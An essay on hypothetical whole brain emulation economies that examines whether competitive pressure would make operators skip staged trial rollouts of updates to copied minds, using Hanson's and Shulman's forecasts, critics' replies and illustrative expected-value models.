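# Competitive Pressure to Skip Staged Exposure in Fast Emulation Economies

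## Emulated minds, clans of copies and staged exposure

A whole brain emulation, or em, is a software model of a particular human brain that behaves much as that person would. If ems existed, whoever ran them could copy and alter them like other software. An operator, meaning the firm, family of copies or other body that decides which version of a mind its copies run, would then face a choice familiar to software maintainers. It could practise staged exposure, giving a change to a small share of copies and to the rest only after seeing how those copies fared. Or it could choose all-at-once deployment, giving every copy the change immediately.

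One argument is that competition would push operators to deploy emulations all at once, removing the protection of a trial period. Nobody can test this directly because human emulations do not exist, so claims about them are forecasts, deductions from formal models or invented illustrations. Operators in existing industries have been observed under competitive pressure, but only with ordinary products and software.

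### Copies, clans and updates

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic procedure as scanning one person's brain in enough detail to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way when run on suitable hardware. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

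On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, building an emulation would require knowing only the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change state from moment to moment. It would not require a theory of the mind or an explanation of why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. This makes emulation look more feasible, but an operator who can run a mind without understanding it cannot tell from the code what a change will do, and watching a changed copy may be the only way to find out.

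The technology is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and place mouse and human emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The startup Eon Systems says it has joined a fly-brain model to a virtual body, but it had not released the part that joins them, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. After a wave of viral fly-brain demonstrations, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

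Copying, by contrast, would need only spare hardware. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes loading an existing emulation into blank hardware to create a second mind with exactly the same memories and habits. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one emulated person a clan. Its members would be much more alike than identical twins, since they would start with the same brain and decades of the same memories. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaotic dynamics to make emulations of the same brain diverge somewhat. Still, whatever upsets one member of a clan has a good chance of upsetting the others.

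An update is any change to existing copies or to the template from which an operator makes new ones. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes updates ranging from mild to drastic. A mild one is training, where an operator finds a teaching method that works and makes future workers from the copy that learned best. More drastically, an operator could alter the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Hanson also allows for a limited set of useful "tweaks" but no wholesale redesign, because he thinks brains remain too poorly understood. A patch to the emulator software that isn't intended to affect the mind also counts as an update.

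Shulman adds that some improvements would depend on the idiosyncrasies of the mind an operator tested them on, while others would carry over to unrelated emulations. If an update's effects are specific to one clan, another clan's good experience with it is weak evidence of safety, and each operator has to run its own trial. If the effects are general, operators can learn from each other, but a bad update can also spread beyond the clan where it began.

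How fast an update spreads would depend partly on how long copies live. In Hanson's forecast, most work is done by "spurs", copies that an emulation makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire by its close. An operator could change the template for these spurs, and nearly every working copy would carry the update by the next morning, without any change to copies already running. Short lives would also make trials less informative, because a copy that lasts a day cannot show a disorder that takes a month to develop. Detecting such a disorder would mean keeping trial copies running for longer, which would take extra hardware.

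### One update and a million copies

In a hypothetical clan, one operator runs all one million copies at human speed, and each copy does one unit of work a day. The operator has a training update that should raise output by 2 percent.

Under staged exposure, the operator first gives the update to 1,000 copies, called canary copies, and watches them for harm. The operator also fixes an observation period, which is the time between this first exposure and the decision to update the remaining copies. In this example, the period is 30 days.

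Suppose the update is sound. The canaries do 2 percent more work, nothing goes wrong, and on day 30 the other 999,000 copies get the update too. By waiting, the operator forgoes the extra 2 percent from those copies for 30 days, which is 599,400 units, or a little over 14 hours of the whole clan's output. Updating every copy at once would have produced those units and done no damage. An operator who only ever saw sound updates would conclude that trials are a waste of time.

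Suppose the update works as promised for nine days, but on the tenth it makes 40 percent of the copies that have it delusional and unable to work. Under staged exposure, 400 canaries break down, the operator withdraws the update, and the other 999,000 copies never receive it. If the operator instead updates every copy at once, 400,000 break down on the same day, and the other 600,000 are left running an update that nobody trusts.

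Saved copies would reduce the loss. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of their own experience, so the operator could restart the affected copies from archives made the day before the update. But each restarted copy would lose about ten days of memory and anything it had learned on the job in that time. If diagnosis and repair took five days, the clan would also lose two million units of work, compared with 2,000 under staged exposure. Restarting the copies would not undo anything they did to other people while deluded.

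It also depends on somebody noticing the problem. A breakdown is easy to notice, but a slow shift in values or loyalties might not be, especially for the minds it happens in. If every copy was updated at once, the operator has no unchanged copies still working to compare with the changed ones. If the clan is its own operator, detection is even harder, because every member who would judge the update has already received it.

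The 400,000 breakdowns are a correlated failure, in which many copies fail together because they share the same flaw. An average can hide the difference between correlated and independent failures. Suppose that a million unrelated workers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakdown this year. About 1,000 of them will have one, and the number will seldom be off by more than a hundred. If a million copies instead share a single change that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling all of them, the expected number of breakdowns is still 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million.

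A firebreak is any separation between groups of copies that stops one fault from reaching all of them. Staged exposure creates a temporary firebreak by withholding the update from 999,000 copies for 30 days. Once those copies receive it, the clan has to rely on another kind of separation, such as a group that stays on the old version. The wider economy can also rely on clans copied from different originals, provided they have not taken the same update.

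The same separations also matter for deliberate attacks. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that where most of the population is digital, cybersecurity breaches could risk mass murder or alteration. They are concerned with intruders rather than careless operators, but an intruder could also use a channel that lets an operator rewrite a million minds in an afternoon. An enforced delay on that channel would hamper both, at least if the intruder could not switch the delay off.

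Canaries do not catch every harm. If a harm strikes one copy in 10,000 at random, all 1,000 canaries would escape it about nine times in ten, and it would then hit about a hundred members of the clan. A 30-day watch would also miss a harm that takes 60 days to appear. Adding more canaries does not always help much, because near-identical copies doing the same job come close to being one test repeated many times. An operator would probably learn more by spreading its canaries over different tasks and histories than by doubling their number.

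### The argument in steps

So far the operator has had no competitors. With rivals in the market, a delay that cost it 14 hours of output may cost it customers or hardware as well, and the argument about staged exposure starts from there:

1. Updates raise output. Better training, mental adjustments or patches let a copy do more work on the same hardware.
2. Waiting postpones the gain. Until the observation period ends, all copies except the canaries work at the old rate.
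3. Rivals punish the delay. An operator who updates sooner can undercut the one who waits, or outbid it for the hardware on which both depend.
4. Operators therefore shorten the observation period or drop it.
5. Faults then reach every copy. When a harmful update comes along, no unexposed group remains, and the result is a correlated failure.

Step 2 is little more than arithmetic, and step 5 is close to it for any update whose flaw survives the operator's pre-release tests. Most of the dispute should therefore be about steps 3 and 4. The obvious objection to them is that competition also punishes disasters. The operator with 400,000 deluded workers loses far more customers to its competitors than one that updated a month late. If operators foresee this, competition gives them a reason to be careful.

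The argument holds up against the reply only if some further condition is met. Part of the damage might fall on people other than the operator, so that the operator's losses understate the harm. Or harmful updates might be rare enough that hasty operators prosper for a long time before adopting one. Even if each update is unlikely to be harmful, the overall risk can be large. Hanson's wage forecast assumes a stock of about 1,000 useful tweaks. If a clan adopted that many changes, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a grave hidden flaw, it would have a 63 percent chance of adopting at least one with such a flaw.

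Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps in this chain. Economic forecasts about emulations address how much updates might add (step 1) and how thin an operator's margins would be when a rival moves first (step 3). Cost calculations for a single operator and software engineers' release algorithms estimate the gain postponed in step 2 and show when waiting is still worthwhile. Models of technology races address how step 3 leads to step 4, assuming that operators choose their precautions deliberately. Selection models don't need that assumption, because clans that skip the wait could outgrow the others without anyone deciding to be reckless. Cases from existing industries can test steps 3, 4 and 5 against real events, though the comparison with copied minds is loose. Norms, contracts, liability and regulation are attempts to stop step 3 from leading to step 4.

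No single published work appears to set out all five steps. The clans and the competitive market come from emulation economics, the pressure to cut precautions from the study of technology races, and the canaries from software release practice. Shulman comes closest to combining them. He describes operators who try educational methods on thousands or even millions of copies and build the next template from the best performers, much like a canary trial. He also warns that competition could force the spread of alterations that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values.

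The operators in Shulman's warning, however, adopt a change despite a recognised risk, and a longer trial would not stop them. In the argument about staged exposure, nobody yet knows whether the change is dangerous, and competition takes away the chance to find out.

Shulman, however, considers experiments on copies a main source of productivity, so an operator who never tested anything would fall behind. This is a good reason to doubt that competition would abolish trials, but a weaker reason to expect long ones. A contest for the most productive copy can stop once it has a winner, while monitoring for slow harm has to continue afterwards. The flawed update in the example worked as promised for nine days, so it could have won a week-long contest.

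## What emulation forecasts say about speed, growth and competition

Hanson has made the most detailed forecasts of what updates would be worth and how thin operators' margins would be. He sketched an economy of copied minds in 1994 and developed it in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). He assumes that emulations are cheap to make and uses standard economics to work out the consequences.

Robin Hanson doesn't claim much certainty for his forecasts in *The Age of Em*. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent without that condition. The scenario also needs emulations to arrive well before human-level AI. Alexander doubted in 2016 that they would, and fast progress in AI since then has made it harder to believe.

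### From cheap copies to low wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an "upload", his earlier word for an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have her skills but none of her possessions, so she agrees only if she thinks it could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high, she can agree even if the copy must take out a loan for its own hardware and repay it from its earnings. Uploads who reason this way keep making copies as long as the wage exceeds their minimum. Each new lawyer pushes the wage down, and the copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest pay that any capable upload will accept.

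Only a few uploads need to think this way, as long as there are too many of them to collude. Lawyers who hold out for higher pay lose their work even though there are more lawyers in total, and a large share of those who remain could be copies of one person. Uploads could enter other trades by borrowing to pay for their training. Hanson compares the economics of training with those of software, where the first version is expensive and further copies are cheap. He suggests that a family of copies might charge well above the cost of running one more worker until it had recovered its training costs. Prices therefore can't fall to running costs, at least not at once, if anybody is going to pay for developing updates.

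Hanson also expected values to change as wages fell. Uploads willing to work for little would soon outnumber the rest, and investors would speed this up by lending to them first. Investors might go further and alter minds with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point. Hanson does not advocate this, but he thinks somebody would do it if it worked. He suspects it would seldom be necessary, because human values already vary enough for investors to find the workers they want. If so, operators could often copy a different person instead of updating the one they already have.

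In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and its supporting utilities once emulations of 1,000 people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful mental tweaks are available. If the hardware and utilities cost a dollar a day, most copies would earn no more than about four dollars a day. The 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages.

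In 1994 Hanson had allowed for an even narrower outcome, in which copies of the first few dozen uploads filled almost all jobs. That could happen if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if hardware was so cheap that the earliest uploads ran very fast and gained a long lead in experience. He imagines that a large clan might have billions of members, so a single all-at-once update could reach a thousand times as many minds as in the earlier example of a million-copy clan.

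### Why output might double every month

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double in weeks or months, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. His 1994 essay refers to a standard model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital. In its simplest form, this is

Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

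where Y is output, K is machines and other capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is one third, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 percent. Doubling both doubles output. Factories can already build machines quickly, but the human population grows slowly, and Hanson argues on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that this is a big limit on growth today. In an emulation economy, a factory that makes computers is also making room for more workers.

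Running emulations faster would add little more to growth than spending the same money on more copies. Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. A kilo-em, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, would therefore cost about as much as 1,000 human-speed copies and do about as much work.

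Hanson estimates the doubling time from how long factories need to reproduce themselves. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he says today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to those they contain. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of the forecast, quotes another estimate on Econlib (2016), based on some 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long.

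Hanson's other method is to extrapolate from history. He divides the human past into foraging, farming and industrial eras, each with much faster growth than the one before, and assumes that growth in the next era will speed up by a similar factor. The economy would then double every one week to one month.

The projected doubling time depends heavily on the figures used for past growth. In round numbers, Hanson says the forager population doubled every 250,000 years, the farming population every 1,000 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 67-fold at the second. Dividing 15 years by these factors gives doubling times of about three weeks and twelve weeks, which is mostly slower than the range he states. Hanson calls the method a weak clue and assumes a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book.

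Caplan calls these arguments "astoundingly weak". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks to hold the economy back, including zoning, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that emulations do badly and humans must do at their own pace. He thinks moving to the most welcoming country would not help much, because even the best jurisdictions have plenty of rules. He gives the historical extrapolation no weight, because almost all claims this fantastic turn out to be false. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

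In the comments under Caplan's post, a reader asked what such an economy would produce. Hanson replied that most of its output would be what emulations need to subsist, such as computers, energy, cooling and communication. Fewer things would then have to double together, but data centres would still need land and power. Caplan later summarized his case on Econlib, where he wrote that the world economy will never double in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied by asking which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in that time.

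Yudkowsky's question is a fair challenge to the word "never", but it doesn't justify the monthly figure. That figure is probably the least secure number in the forecast, because it requires the whole supply chain to expand about as fast as a factory can copy its own machines. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson gives a slightly looser forecast, with the economy doubling "every few months or faster" after a transition of about a decade.

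### Clock time and subjective time

A month would feel longer to an emulation that runs faster than a human brain. Clock time is time in the physical world, and subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. Subjective time is clock time multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human's. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, lives through 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, in each day on the clock.

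In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the typical emulation speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000 times. Distance is one constraint, because minds can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals arrive faster than they can react. For kilo-ems, which run at 1,000 times human speed, Hanson puts the limit at about 15 kilometres. Light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. Much faster minds would notice delays when dealing with colleagues across a city, while much slower ones would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

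The table applies these speeds to an economy that doubles every 30 days.

| Speed relative to a human | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time for output to double | Growth per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 30 days | about 4,600-fold |
| 250 | 35 hours | 21 years | 3.4 percent |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 82 years | 0.85 percent |
| 4,000 | 2.2 hours | about 330 years | 0.2 percent |

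Growth that looked explosive to humans would seem slow to fast emulations. Over a working life of 80 subjective years, a kilo-em would see output roughly double. That is less than a fifth of today's growth rate of about 4.7 percent a year, which doubles output every 15 years. If Caplan is right about growth, the kilo-em would see almost none. Even at 8 percent per clock year, output would take nine clock years to double, or 9,000 years of a kilo-em's experience.

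Physical processes don't speed up with the minds that depend on them. A machine that takes a day to build keeps a kilo-em customer, who runs at 1,000 times human speed, waiting 2.7 subjective years. Thinking, negotiating and copying software can happen much faster, so a rival's managers could study an operator's new update and respond within hours of clock time. The 30-day observation period in the earlier example would give canaries running at kilo-em speed 82 years of subjective experience.

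### Whether the forecast implies hasty updates

Hanson expects an emulation economy to eliminate less productive firms and practices faster than ours does, with firms charging lower markups. One reason is that a successful emulation firm could duplicate a whole team that already works well, whereas a successful human firm has to recruit and train people before it can expand. The emulation firm might not have to wait for new hardware either, because whoever rents out the existing machines could replace a weaker clan's copies with a stronger clan's as soon as the stronger clan offered higher rent.

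Caplan accepts this part of the forecast. In a follow-up on Econlib, he judged five randomly chosen pages of the book passage by passage. He rejected most of them, but thought it reasonable that emulations would replace inefficient arrangements more quickly and agreed that copied teams would displace weaker firms. A reader can therefore reject the monthly doubling and still expect rivals to displace a slow operator.

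In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson expects most innovation to consist of many small improvements that workers make on the job, which suggests that updates would also be frequent. An operator that finds one useful improvement a week and gives each a 30-day trial will usually have four or five trials running at once. It may not be able to tell which change caused a problem if the trials share the same canaries, but using separate groups requires more canaries. It could also bundle the improvements into one monthly release, but some would then wait weeks for their trial to begin. More frequent improvements therefore make it more tempting to declare the small ones safe without a trial.

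Low wages are weaker evidence of pressure to skip staged exposure than they seem, because a worker's wage is not the same as an operator's margin. Suppose a clan is its own operator, so wages are its revenue and hardware is its main cost. Near the bottom of Hanson's range, the clan might spend $98 on hardware out of every $100 it earns. If its rivals adopt an update that raises output by 2 percent, and competition lowers prices to match, the clan's revenue falls to about $98 and almost all of its surplus disappears. Near the top of the range, the clan spends only $25 out of every $100, and the same fall in prices reduces its surplus from $75 to $73. Hanson's forecast therefore includes both clans that can hardly afford to wait and clans that could finish a long trial without much trouble.

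Some of Hanson's other claims suggest less pressure to hurry. He thinks innovation would matter less to emulations than it does to us, because more of their growth would come from adding hardware and workers. But he still thinks it would matter greatly, and his claim is about the growth of the whole economy. An update that adds almost nothing to total growth could still decide which of two clans keeps a contract. His suggestion in *Variations* does more to weaken the case for haste. After an initial burst of exploration, he expects the range of feasible mental tweaks to keep growing slowly, but perhaps without adding much value, and an operator who expects little value from the next tweak would lose little by testing it first.

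Hanson also thinks employers would want productivity to vary widely among trainees but little among workers. An operator can copy the best trainee and discard the rest, while an unpredictable worker mostly causes problems for its team. This gives operators a reason to experiment freely on trainees and to be more careful with minds already at work. But experiments on trainees, like Shulman's contests, could end before a slow harm appeared.

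In Hanson's forecast, the most valuable tweaks and the thinnest margins therefore seem to come at different times. Tweaks would be most valuable early on, when operators knew least about their effects. But wages become low only after emulations of 1,000 people have competed and 1,000 tweaks have been discovered, so early operators might earn enough to wait. Later operators would have thinner margins but less to gain from each tweak. The pressure to skip trials might be greatest between these periods, if wages fell before the valuable tweaks ran out. Hanson's figures don't show whether this would happen or how long it would last.

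Training and software patches could sustain the pressure to skip staged exposure after mental tweaks had lost their value. A clan that moved into a new trade would need new training, and its first months there might be worth a great deal. An operator that found a security hole would want to close it everywhere at once, even if the patch added nothing to output.

### Docile workers and light regulation

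The forecasts so far assume that emulations behave much like ambitious human workers. Caplan thinks people would instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with little personal life who are content to serve. He expects humans to own these emulations outright. Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan* that when he asked Caplan how accurate the book was, Caplan answered that this choice of workers would make at least 90 percent of its details wrong.

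Hanson has two replies to the idea that owners would simply control emulations. He argues that control is often harder than it looks, citing how little stockholders have over public companies. He also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, since an owner who stopped paying a worker would still have to pay for its hardware.

This disagreement affects who the operator is. A clan that governs itself would be deciding about its own minds, and its members might refuse an untested change. Docile workers would not refuse, and a human owner would lose output in the breakdown but would not personally suffer it. Human owners would also be slow: if one took two days to review a trial report, kilo-em workers would wait five and a half years of their own time for the decision. An owner in a competitive market would have a strong reason to let somebody faster decide.

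Alexander thinks operators would use updates to make workers docile. He expects employers to keep workers on the equivalent of stimulants at all times, and perhaps to control their reward centres directly, until they were "cogs" that no longer fell in love or thought about anything except the task. He expects tweaks that suppress sexual desire to arrive about ten minutes into the new era. He also points out that emulation would make randomised trials very easy, because an operator could restore any copy that died. In the future he describes, operators would use such trials to make workers more productive, not to protect them.

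In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the benefit doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. Mind wandering takes time from the current task but helps workers notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who ignore office relationships tend to lose out to those who cultivate them. Hanson doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early emulation era, though he offers no assurances about the long run.

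If Hanson is right, an update that stopped minds from wandering would look excellent in a short trial, because the canaries would finish more tasks. The harm would appear only later, after they missed a problem that a less focused worker would have caught. His reply makes drastic updates seem less profitable, but long observation periods more valuable.

A commenter on Hanson's post argued that small improvements would be enough to transform an industry. No company would turn down an emulation that did the same work with 10 percent less processing power. If its copies paid 5 percent of their wages to the researchers who had improved it, those researchers would collect 5 percent of the industry's wages until somebody did better. This is a stronger argument for haste than Alexander's because it doesn't require a drastic change to anybody's mind. But the researchers' income would end sooner if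 the improved emulation broke down after a month.

The bioethicist James Hughes objected to the unregulated market itself. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called the scenario of Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". The two men debated by email in 2006, and a journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes would want strong regulation to slow the economy if it began to double every couple of weeks. He also proposed limits on copying, a maximum working week and a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal. That ban would cover some of the updates that Alexander fears, whether or not an operator had tested them.

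Hanson replied that he had never recommended having no regulation. Economists usually begin with a lightly regulated model because it is the simplest, and then add rules to see what changes. The forecast therefore assumes low regulation, and it cannot show that governments would leave emulation markets alone or that a required trial period would fail.

He did argue that rules become harder to enforce the further they depart from what the market would do. In his example, hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year, and the law sets a minimum wage of $100. A business with 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year to comply. Its founder could instead run 10,000 secret copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to complain. Preventing this would require intrusive inspections, and Hanson and Hughes agreed that it would also require global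 governance, since employers could otherwise move to places without the rule.

The temptation to evade a trial period would usually be much smaller. The founder in Hanson's example saves up to 99 percent of his wage bill every year as long as he isn't caught. An operator who secretly skipped a 30-day trial of a 2 percent improvement would make a one-time gain of a little over 14 hours of output, and would risk the update being harmful.

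## What one operator gains and loses by waiting

Even an operator with no rivals has to decide whether a trial is worth delaying an improvement. That depends on how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and how often canaries would reveal it in time. The choice is easier to calculate without rivals.

### The longest wait that pays

This model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A clan produces Y units of output a day, and a sound update would raise that by a share g. The update has a probability p of being harmful, and the operator would lose L units if every copy received a harmful update. The operator can update every copy today, or it can update a share c of them as canaries and watch them for T days. The canaries reveal a harmful update with probability d. If they reveal nothing, the operator updates the remaining copies after the T days.

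Canaries receive the update on the first day under both plans, so the choice depends only on what happens to the other copies, which make up a share 1 − c of the clan.

- With probability 1 − p, the update is sound. Waiting costs these copies T days of improvement, which is (1 − c) g Y T.
- With probability p × d, the update is harmful and the canaries reveal it. Waiting spares the other copies damage of (1 − c) L.
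- With probability p × (1 − d), the update is harmful and the canaries miss it. The other copies suffer the same damage as they would have without a trial, only later.

Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the expected gain from staged exposure:

(1 − c) × [p d L − (1 − p) g Y T]

Staged exposure therefore pays when

p d L > (1 − p) g Y T

The canary share cancels out of this condition. Each additional copy held back delays one copy's improvement and protects one copy from harm, so both sides grow in the same proportion. The share still affects how much the operator can gain by waiting, since an operator that makes 90 percent of its copies canaries has only the other 10 percent left to protect. A larger group of canaries is also more likely to reveal a rare fault, which raises d.

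The cancellation assumes that damage is proportional to the number of copies harmed. If a clan needs healthy members to repair the sick ones, losing everybody does more than ten times as much damage as losing a tenth, and staged exposure is worth more than the formula implies.

Suppose the update has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, canaries would reveal the harm half the time, harm to every copy would lose the operator 30 days of output, and a sound update adds 2 percent to output. Waiting then saves an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × 30, or 0.15 days of output (3.6 hours). Each day of waiting gives up an expected 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.0198 days of output (a little under half an hour). The expected saving and loss are equal for a wait of about 7.6 days. A 30-day wait is not worthwhile, because it gives up about 14 hours of output to save 3.6.

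The result is very sensitive to the inputs, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Change from the example | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.6 days |
| Chance of harm is 0.1 percent | 18 hours |
| Chance of harm is 10 percent | 83 days |
| Canaries reveal 10 percent of harmful updates | 1.5 days |
| Harm costs 2 days of output | 12 hours |
| Harm costs a year of output | 92 days |
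| A sound update adds 0.2 percent | 76 days |

Nobody knows these quantities for emulations, so the model cannot predict how long an operator would wait. It does suggest that an operator following its own interest would test drastic updates thoroughly and be tempted to rush routine ones. A drastic alteration of the kind that Shulman expects to fail more often than not might have a 50 percent chance of causing harm. If the other numbers stay the same, even a two-year trial would then be worthwhile. A routine training update that has almost always worked before would justify a wait of only hours.

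The row where the harm equals two days of lost output matches the earlier example of a million-copy clan, in which 40 percent of the copies lost five days of work. The fault appeared on the tenth day, so a trial had to last at least ten days to catch it. An operator that counted only lost work would run a ten-day trial only if it put the chance of such a fault above 9 percent. The loss is this small because the operator can restart the broken copies from archives, so cheap archives weaken its own reason to run trials.

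But archives help only if somebody is willing to use them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a mind may change its motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and that the new motives may then make it unwilling to change back. For a clan that governs itself, L could then be the loss of everything its members used to care about. An operator weighing its own interests, however, would count only the damage it had to bear.

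Comparing expected values also means treating a certain small loss as equivalent to a small chance of a large one, which a poor clan might not do. A clan that spends $98 of every $100 it earns on hardware would need 1,500 days, or about four years, to save enough to cover 30 days of lost output. If it cannot borrow that much, a harmful update ends it. It therefore has reason to wait longer than 7.6 days, even though each day of waiting hurts it more than it would hurt a rich clan.

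### How long to watch, and how many copies

If half of harmful updates come to light within 7.6 days, that is the longest wait that beats having no trial, but it may not be the best one. With the same numbers, an extra day of watching benefits the operator only if it raises the chance of catching a fault by at least 6.6 percentage points, because each point gains 0.003 days of output and the extra day loses 0.0198.

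Suppose that each week of the canaries' experience reveals half of the harmful updates still undetected. The operator catches about 9 percent of harmful updates on the first day of a trial and fewer on each later day. At human speed, it does best to stop after about four days, when it has caught only a third of them. The other two thirds reach every copy, even though the operator has no rivals and has calculated correctly.

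More canaries would help catch faults that strike at random. A fault that affects one copy in 10,000 would usually not appear among 1,000 canaries, but a group of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case. In a clan of a million, 30,000 canaries are only 3 percent of the copies.

Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, build this advantage into a model of software releases. They assume that the rate at which people find defects is proportional to the number of users. In their example, a new version goes to 50 testers, then to 1,000 users, and then to 10,000 at full release. The 1,000 users find defects 20 times as fast as the testers, and the 10,000 find them 200 times as fast. But a failure at full release causes ten times as much downtime as one among the first 1,000 users.

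On this view, exposing more copies is partly a way of testing them, so an impatient operator could argue that deploying every copy at once is the quickest test. That argument works for ordinary bugs that users can report and developers can fix. It works much less well for a disorder that takes 60 days to develop, because a million copies would all show it on the same day that a thousand would have.

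Pritchard and colleagues expect no single schedule to suit everyone, since makers of safety-critical software will tolerate more delay to avoid failures. They also let a learning algorithm choose when to move between stages, using a record of 136 defects that testers had found over about 25 hours. On average, its schedules gave 2.8 times as much downtime, or took 2.7 times as long to deliver, as the best fixed schedules. The researchers picked those fixed schedules using the whole record, which an operator would not have when choosing a schedule.

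### What running faster changes

A kilo-em experiences a subjective year in 0.365 clock days. In the example, waiting that long would lose the clan about ten minutes of output. The expected saving is still 3.6 hours, so the trial is well worth running.

Faster canaries also make a more thorough trial worthwhile. If each subjective week reveals half of the remaining faults, the best trial for kilo-ems lasts about 1.8 hours of clock time, or 74 subjective days. It catches more than 999 in every 1,000 harmful updates, while the best trial at human speed catches one in three. This is probably the best reason to think that fast emulations would keep some form of staged exposure.

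The advantage disappears, however, if the damage shrinks along with the wait. The calculation assumed that a harmful update still causes the loss of 30 clock days of output. If the main loss is time that kilo-ems spend on diagnosis and retraining, that work also goes 1,000 times faster. Thirty subjective days of lost output then amount to only 43 clock minutes, and the longest worthwhile wait is 7.6 subjective days, or 11 clock minutes. A trial lasting a subjective year would be too long. Higher speed favours waiting only when some of the damage does not shrink with emulation speed, as when the copies wreck machinery or drive away human customers.

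Observation has the same limits. Speed shortens the wait for faults that develop through a mind's own experience, such as a slow loss of motivation, a habit that hardens over months or a gradual shift in loyalties. It doesn't shorten the wait for faults that appear only when a building settles, a crop fails or a machine wears out. If the copies advise human patients, a trial that must follow the patients for a month takes a month at any speed. A clan whose customers are also kilo-ems would learn their reactions within hours.

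How quickly an operator can test a change in motor skills depends on the size of the body the emulation controls. Hanson expects a faster emulation to find a proportionally smaller body natural to control, so an operator could run these tests quickly in tiny robots. But a copy that drives a full-sized crane would still have to wait for the crane to move.

Operators could remove some of the slow steps. Shulman imagines putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while watching their software directly, to find out where their loyalties lie. An operator could stage a bribe or an emergency on a canary's first morning instead of waiting for a real one. Emulations could also do part of the human reviewers' job. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. A saved kilo-em could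 read in hours what would take a human years, and it would judge the change by the clan's earlier values. Its approval would be less reliable if it shared a blind spot with the canaries.

An operator whose workers run at human speed could speed up only the canaries, but on Hanson's estimate one kilo-em canary, running at 1,000 times human speed, would cost as much as 1,000 canaries at human speed. Either option gives 1,000 subjective days of experience per clock day. The fast canary could show in nine hours what the update does over a subjective year, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one copy in 10,000. The 1,000 slow canaries would have a better chance of finding that rare fault, but they would need a year to reveal a fault that takes a year of experience to appear. A mix of fast and slow canaries would test for both kinds of fault, but less well than a larger budget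 would allow.

If rivals speed up equally, their update cycles shorten too. Suppose an operator finds a 2 percent improvement every week at human speed and holds each one back for 30 days. It stays about four improvements behind an operator that does not wait, and its copies do about 8 percent less work. If both instead run at 1,000 times human speed and find such an improvement every subjective week, a trial lasting one subjective year leaves the operator that waits 52 improvements behind, and its copies do about 64 percent less work.

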